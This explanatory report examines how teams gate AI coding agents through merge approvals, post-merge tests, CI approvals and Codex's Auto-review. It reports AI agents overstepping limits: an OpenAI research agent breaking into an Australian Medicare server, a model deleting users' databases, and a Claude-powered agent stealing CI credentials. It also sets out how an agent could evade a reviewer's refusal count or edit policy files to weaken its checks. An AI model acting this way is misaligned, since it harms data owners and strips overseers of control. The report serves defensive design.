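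Being "in the loop" may also involve less than reading the code. In July an Anthropic employee told Willison that the company's internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works in chat channels, landed 65% of its product engineering team's pull requests. A user can tell Claude Tag once to propose a fix for every bug reported in a channel, and it will keep doing so for as long as the channel exists. Nobody requests each fix individually, so it is unclear who would count as the human author.

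When the classifier doesn't require human approval, only other Claude agents review the change. paddo argues that their votes are not independent, and offers some evidence from a second model's reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one bug that proved real, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of the bugs counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out.

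These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. Some commits arrived between the two reviews, one large pull request produced 12 of the 29 serious results, and Claude itself judged which findings were correct. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. But in paddo's separate coding benchmark, one Claude model failed the same two tests in all four runs, while a Google model passed them every time. Adding another company's model would be a cheap way to make the AI reviews more independent.

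The process can meet the other three tests, with some conditions. **The first test**, that every route passes through the gate, requires that nobody can push directly to main or skip the checks. Feature flags add another route, because turning on a flag releases code already on main to users without a merge. An agent that controls the flags could release unfinished code to everyone, so the team has to restrict the flags as well as the branch.

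**Exact coverage** is strong for the automated checks, because the merge queue tests the change together with the latest version of the main branch. Human approval can cover the exact revision only where the classifier or a path rule requires that approval.

For the fourth test, control of the rules, it helps that a person must approve changes to the check files. According to paddo, the team also turns past incidents into test cases for its AI reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that does not raise the score. That should catch careless edits, but it might miss an edit that makes the reviewer ignore a kind of harm the company has never experienced.

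The monorepo has a further problem with this test because Anthropic built both Scion, the system that stores the code, and Antique, the review tool. A team of seven built them and moved the company onto them in five months (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic's Scion*). Unlike GitHub's customers, a company that builds its own review tool can rewrite it, so the company has to treat the tool's source code as part of the review rules. An agent that could change and deploy Antique could change what counts as an approval.

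### From "a human call" to a setting

When Anthropic launched its AI reviewer as a product in March, it told customers that the reviewer would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". The reviewer had raised the share of Anthropic's own pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%. At that stage, it was meant to help human approvers cover more code. According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's product documentation as of June, the reviewer's findings neither approved nor blocked a pull request.

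Anthropic now sells Claude Ship, a set of agents for pull requests. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, dates its beta launch to the week of 24 November. One of the agents, Claude Approvals, can post an approving review if the customer's policy file allows it, and this review can satisfy GitHub's requirement when only one approval is needed.

The policy sets the number of "seats", or people who must approve a change, and the author can fill one. With two seats, Ana can write a change to the refund code and Ben can approve it. With one seat, Ana can fill it herself. With none, a bot's pull request can merge without anyone looking at it. Anthropic also warns that a rule allowing Claude to approve doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. To prevent this, customers have to require that the change pass a review before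 Claude can approve it.

Two features make the policy harder to weaken. When several rules match a change, the strictest one applies, so if refunds always need two approvers, a classifier that rates a refund change as harmless cannot lower that number. The check also reads the policy from the default branch, not from the pull request under review. But the policy file contains the setting that switches between enforcement and "observe mode", in which the check normally doesn't block merges. An agent that got a small edit to that setting approved could disable the policy for later pull requests, so changes to the policy file need human approval.

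Claude Code's `/ship` command opens a pull request and responds to check results and reviewers' comments. As another safeguard, it will not commit files that set rules, such as anything in the `.claude/` or `.github/` directories, according to Osmani (2026) in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*. This reduces accidents, but the restriction applies only to `/ship`, so an agent that can run Git directly could still commit those files.

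Anthropic's advice to customers varies. *AI in the PR review loop*, a lesson in its training course, describes a setup in which a separate human, the code owner, must still approve any change to owned code. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* reserves human review for regulated and critical code, so a customer who follows it has to decide which code is critical before an agent changes it.

### More merges and a lower share of reverts

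According to Wang, the Claude Code team was merging more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, and the share it later reverted had dropped by over 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and that share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%.

This is encouraging, especially for a team that was reducing human review. But the review process may not explain the improvement, because the company's models were changing too. Willison's annotated chart marks the public release of several new Claude models between June and early September, and better models may have written better code. The team's recovery methods could also lower the revert rate, since a pull request may never count as reverted if an engineer turns off a flag or fixes the fault with a new change. As at the firm that He and colleagues studied, reverts also reflect only the problems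 that someone noticed.

The team tracks incidents as well as reverts, which should reveal some of the failures that engineers fix without a revert. It also measures how long each pull request waits for a person and how many human approvals it receives. Wang counts the time people spend repairing bad code as part of the time spent on review, so skipping reviews saves no time if engineers spend those hours on repairs instead.

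The team acknowledges that the process is incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team says it still lacks one control, and notes that one reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

### Tests that run after the merge

The Claude Code team still tests each change before it merges, which becomes difficult in a repository as busy as the monorepo. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's automated build and test jobs increased 25-fold in six months.

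*The merge queue is the new bottleneck* (2026) shows why waiting for tests becomes impractical. If the tests take 30 minutes and changes merge one at a time, at most 48 can merge in a day. Testing changes in batches helps, but 30,000 merges a day would require batches of 625. If each change had a 0.1% chance of breaking the tests, only about 54% of those batches would pass, and at 1%, almost none would. A queue can test several batches at once, so this isn't a hard limit, but failed batches would waste a lot of computing time.

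According to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, Google limits testing before the merge because developers submit so many changes. After the merge, it periodically runs the tests that the changes could affect.

Moving tests after the merge makes deployment a second gate. The web shop's live servers copy whatever reaches main, so if the shop only moved its `test` check after the merge, customers would receive untested code. The shop would also have to deploy only versions that had passed, and prevent agents from deploying other versions or overriding a failure. The four tests for a permission boundary then apply to deployment too, and the test result has to be for the exact version that goes live.

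People may still approve changes before the merge, but with less evidence than they used to have. Ana would approve the delivery fix without knowing whether it broke the checkout page. If the test later failed on a version containing hundreds of new changes, someone would have to find which one caused the failure, and other changes might already depend on it.

A deployment gate also doesn't protect systems that run code directly from the repository. Anthropic's automated jobs check out code about 25 million times a day, and developers' machines, agents' sandboxes and research jobs check out more. Any of these that use the latest version of the main branch could run a harmful change, with whatever credentials they have, before the later tests finish.

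The gate should also confirm that the expected tests ran. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how a feature flag caused 44 tests to go missing. Claude found the cause, and the company reverted the flag. Missing tests can't fail, so a gate that looked only for failures would have missed the problem.

### When reversal can replace approval

The case for relying on fast reversal is that most bad changes do harm gradually, while review delays good and bad changes alike. The expected harm from a change is roughly

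p × (h × t + L),

where p is the chance that the change is harmful, h is the harm it does per hour, t is the number of hours before someone reverses it, and L is the harm that remains afterwards.

Suppose a faulty delivery fix overcharges customers by €50 an hour. The harm is €1,200 if the shop notices after a day, but only €50 if a flag lets Ana turn the fix off after an hour, and she can refund the money. With a 2% chance of such a fault, the expected harm with the flag is €1. A five-minute review at €120 an hour costs €10, so the shop does better to ship the fix and watch it.

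Suppose a change to the customer database has only a 0.01% chance of leaking every address, but a leak would do €1 million of harm that Ana couldn't undo by reverting the change. The expected harm is €100. If reviewers caught half of such faults, a €10 review would prevent €50 of harm on average. A classifier that considered only the chance of a fault would send the delivery fix to a person and let the database change ship without review.

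Anthropic accidentally included a file in a published Claude Code package that exposed the program's full source code, as *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) explains. The company removed the file but could not reverse the leak, because outsiders already had copies and were publishing analyses. A staged release would not have helped much, since one early user could have shared the file with everyone. An automated check of the package's contents before publication might have stopped the leak. If a leak exposes a password or key, the company can replace it, but replacing it doesn't recover any data already copied.

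Some changes can also break the mechanism needed to undo them. If a faulty update disables Claude Code's auto-updater on users' machines, Anthropic can't use the updater to deliver the fix. This may be why changes to the auto-updater always need a person's approval, even though most are probably harmless.

Reversal also starts only when someone notices a problem, so it is a poor defence against a hidden attack. If a planted instruction led an agent to send a few customer addresses to an outside server each day, months could pass before anyone noticed. The web shop could therefore rely on flags and reverts for its page layout and delivery charges, and require approval in advance for code that exports customer data, deletes records or pays out money.

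## What agents can do before anything is merged

A merge gate controls only what enters a protected branch. An agent that can query the web shop's customer database can run a query while it works on the delivery fix and send the result to another server. Requiring approval for code that exports customer data keeps the agent from shipping such code, but it doesn't prevent this export, which requires no merge.

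### Harms that need no merge

How much harm an agent can do before a merge depends on where it runs and which credentials it holds.

| What the agent does | What it needs | Example at the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs commands | A shell on a machine that can reach the data | Deletes the order database while clearing up test files |
| Uses the network | An open internet connection | Uploads customers' addresses |
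| Reads secrets | Passwords or keys in files, settings or logs | Finds the payment provider's key |
| Calls outside services | A key for the service | Refunds real orders while testing the refund code |
| Publishes a package | A token for the package registry | Releases a faulty version of the shop's plugin |
| Deploys | Credentials for the live servers | Puts its own branch online |

In July 2026, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire working databases without authorisation, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Required review does not prevent this kind of harm, because the model acts on the data directly. A database login without permission to delete would prevent some of it.

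Leaks are harder to prevent because an agent has many ways to send data out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how an agent that follows a planted instruction could search configuration files and logs for passwords and keys, then upload them or hide them in a public issue, comment or pull request. In a public repository, opening a pull request publishes its contents whether or not anyone merges it.

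GitHub therefore limits its own agent's internet access with a firewall that is on by default. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to set the firewall for all repositories, but unless they do, each repository has its own setting, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). In that case, an agent with a repository administrator's login might be able to turn the firewall off. GitHub says the firewall always allows the connections Copilot needs to work with GitHub, so it cannot block the route through a public pull request.

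A team can require a merge before publishing or deployment by restricting the registry token and deployment credentials to a release job that runs from main. An agent that has copies of those credentials on its own machine can still publish or deploy code that hasn't been merged.

### Checks that run unreviewed code

Automated checks are a risk because the code host has to run a change to test it, usually before anyone has read it. This risk is easy to overlook because teams think of the checks as protection.

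Suppose the web shop's `test` workflow makes a trial payment using a key from the payment provider. The agent's pull request adds a new test file. When the workflow runs that file, its code can do anything the job can, including reading the key and sending it elsewhere. Ana may reject the pull request an hour later, but by then the key has leaked.

An automated attacker exploited this weakness in public repositories in February and March 2026. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a warning for the Open Source Security Foundation, described a campaign that opened pull requests to make projects' workflows run its code and leak their credentials. The GitHub account behind it called itself a security research agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5. InfoQ (2026) reported that the attacker's code had run in five of the seven repositories it targeted. The security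 company StepSecurity, which followed the campaign for a few days longer, counted at least six.

Without anyone merging its pull requests, the attacker used a check that ran before the merge to steal a token from one project. The token could push commits and merge pull requests. If the main branch requires approval and the token cannot bypass the rules, a thief can merge only approved changes. Otherwise, the thief can push straight to main.

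These pull requests came from outsiders. GitHub ordinarily withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a fork, but a team's own agent can have more access because it pushes to a branch inside the repository. Robinson recommends requiring maintainers to approve workflow runs for outside contributors, giving workflows read-only tokens by default, and keeping test workflows separate from those that release or deploy.

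### Approving Copilot's workflow runs

GitHub treats Copilot's coding agent like an outside contributor. When the agent opens a pull request or pushes to it, the workflows don't run until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises that person to inspect the changes first, especially those to workflow files. But test files and build scripts need the same attention, because the workflows run them too.

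On 13 March 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip the human approval required before Copilot coding agent's Actions workflows run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* says that waiting for approval slows Copilot down, but that running workflows at once may expose tokens, secrets and repository permissions.

If Copilot needs five test runs to finish the delivery fix, and Ana takes half an hour on average to respond to each request, the default approval requirement adds two and a half hours. Reading each revision for five minutes takes her another 25 minutes. An agent can avoid some of this delay by running many tests in its own environment before it pushes. With the approval turned off, Copilot gets its results as soon as the tests finish, but five unread revisions run with whatever access the workflows have. If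 Ana approves the runs without reading the revisions, unread code still runs with that access, and Copilot still has to wait for her.

Skipping the approval is reasonable if the workflows have a read-only token and no secrets, since hostile code could steal little. The web shop could run its ordinary tests this way and hold back the trial payment until Ana has read the change. Moving the trial payment to a separate workflow isn't enough, though, because Copilot might edit another workflow to request the same key. The shop has to restrict access to the key itself, and on some plans GitHub can withhold a secret from a job until a named person approves.

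The default pause applies only to Copilot. If Ana runs a different agent through her own login, GitHub treats its pushes as hers and starts the workflows immediately.

### Approving the plan, each action or the finished change

A team can involve a person before the merge by requiring approval of a workflow run, of the agent's plan, or of each action that would take the agent outside its sandbox, an environment that limits which files and connections it can use. For example, if the web shop asks an agent to upgrade its payment library from version 4 to version 5, the shop can require a person to approve the agent's plan for the upgrade.

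The agent's plan is to install version 5, adapt the refund code and test it against the payment provider's practice server. Ana notices that version 5 no longer supports a payment method that many customers use, and stops the work before it starts. If she had approved the plan, though, her approval would not have forced the agent to follow it.

While it works, the agent asks to download the new library and then to connect to the payment provider. Whoever answers these requests can see that the second would reach the live server instead of the test server, and can refuse it. But they can tell almost nothing from a connection request about whether the new refund code is correct.

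When Ben reviews the finished pull request, he sees that version 5 expects amounts in cents, while the shop's code still passes them in euros, so a customer owed €50 would get 50 cents. He cannot see whether the agent charged a real card during testing, or whether the downloaded library read a password when the agent installed it, because neither would change the shop's code.

| Approval of | The approver sees | The approver misses | Harm it is best placed to prevent |
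|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The intended steps | Everything the agent then does | Work on the wrong task |
| Each action that leaves the sandbox | The exact command or connection | Actions inside the sandbox, and most faults in the code | Leaks, deletions and real payments |
| The finished change | Every changed line and the test results | What the agent did along the way | Faulty code reaching customers |

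A careful team might want all three for a payment library, but they require different amounts of attention. Ana reads one plan, and Ben reads the change once or a few times. An agent on a long task may ask to leave its sandbox dozens of times, and people who get that many requests may start approving them by habit.

### Codex's Auto-review

Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to choose between approving actions frequently and granting full access without oversight. In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second Codex agent, instead of a person, reviews requests to leave the sandbox.

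OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls replacing the human reviewer with an agent "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The limits on files and network access stay the same, as does the list of actions that need approval, but the swap can still change what the coding agent gets to do. The reviewing agent may accept a connection that a person would have refused. A repository that starts counting Copilot's approvals has the same problem, since the number of required approvals stays the same but a person no longer has to give all of them.

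The reviewing agent sees a compact transcript of the conversation, including relevant commands and their output, and the exact action proposed. It can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. Its policy is to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security and causing serious, irreversible damage. It does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning, so it can't be persuaded by that reasoning, but it also can't notice a harmful intention there. Instructions planted in a web page may appear in the transcript and influence the reviewer too.

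After a refusal, Codex tells the main agent to find a safer way or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by a workaround. It backs up this instruction by stopping the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. But any review that doesn't end in a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals, so an agent that made harmless requests in between could get ten attempts instead of three. If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful attempts, as in the earlier example, this would raise the agent's chance of getting one through from 49% to about 89%. An agent that has only misunderstood its task may well give up after one refusal.

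In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions that reach it, and that Codex often finds a safer way after a refusal. The high approval rate makes the feature convenient, but it doesn't measure safety. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer approves 99% whether it refuses those 10 or refuses 10 harmless ones instead. OpenAI's tests with dangerous actions are more relevant to safety, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review did well on them.

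The main limitation is that Auto-review evaluates only an agent's requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. If the payment key is inside the sandbox and the sandbox allows connections to the live payment server, the agent can charge a real card without asking. Broad exceptions also let the agent act without review. OpenAI recommends exempting precise commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, and warns against exempting every command that starts with `python` or `curl`, because those programs can do almost anything.

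Auto-review also has a policy that the agent must not control. A user can replace this policy in a local configuration file, so an agent that could edit that file could choose the standard for its own requests. A company can prevent this by setting the policy centrally, which overrides the local file.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server without proposing a change to anyone's code. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics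 on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

The agent found a way to run commands on the site's server without an account or password. According to OpenAI's notification to the government, the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or deleted anything.

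Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and that nobody had asked the agent to break in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident was "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

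The agent did not have to pass a merge gate to reach the server. Requiring approval of its plan would probably not have helped either, because research into medical spending sounds harmless. Requiring approval of individual actions might have worked, but only if the approver examined the commands that the agent sent to the site. Someone asked only whether the agent could visit a public statistics site would have had good reason to agree. Fixing the server's vulnerability would have stopped the breach whatever OpenAI did.

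The incident involved an internal research agent with weaker safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often commercial coding agents do such things. But it shows how slowly people can learn of an action that needs nobody's approval. According to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing how its models had behaved in billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency's security staff first looked at the message the next day, twelve weeks after the breach.
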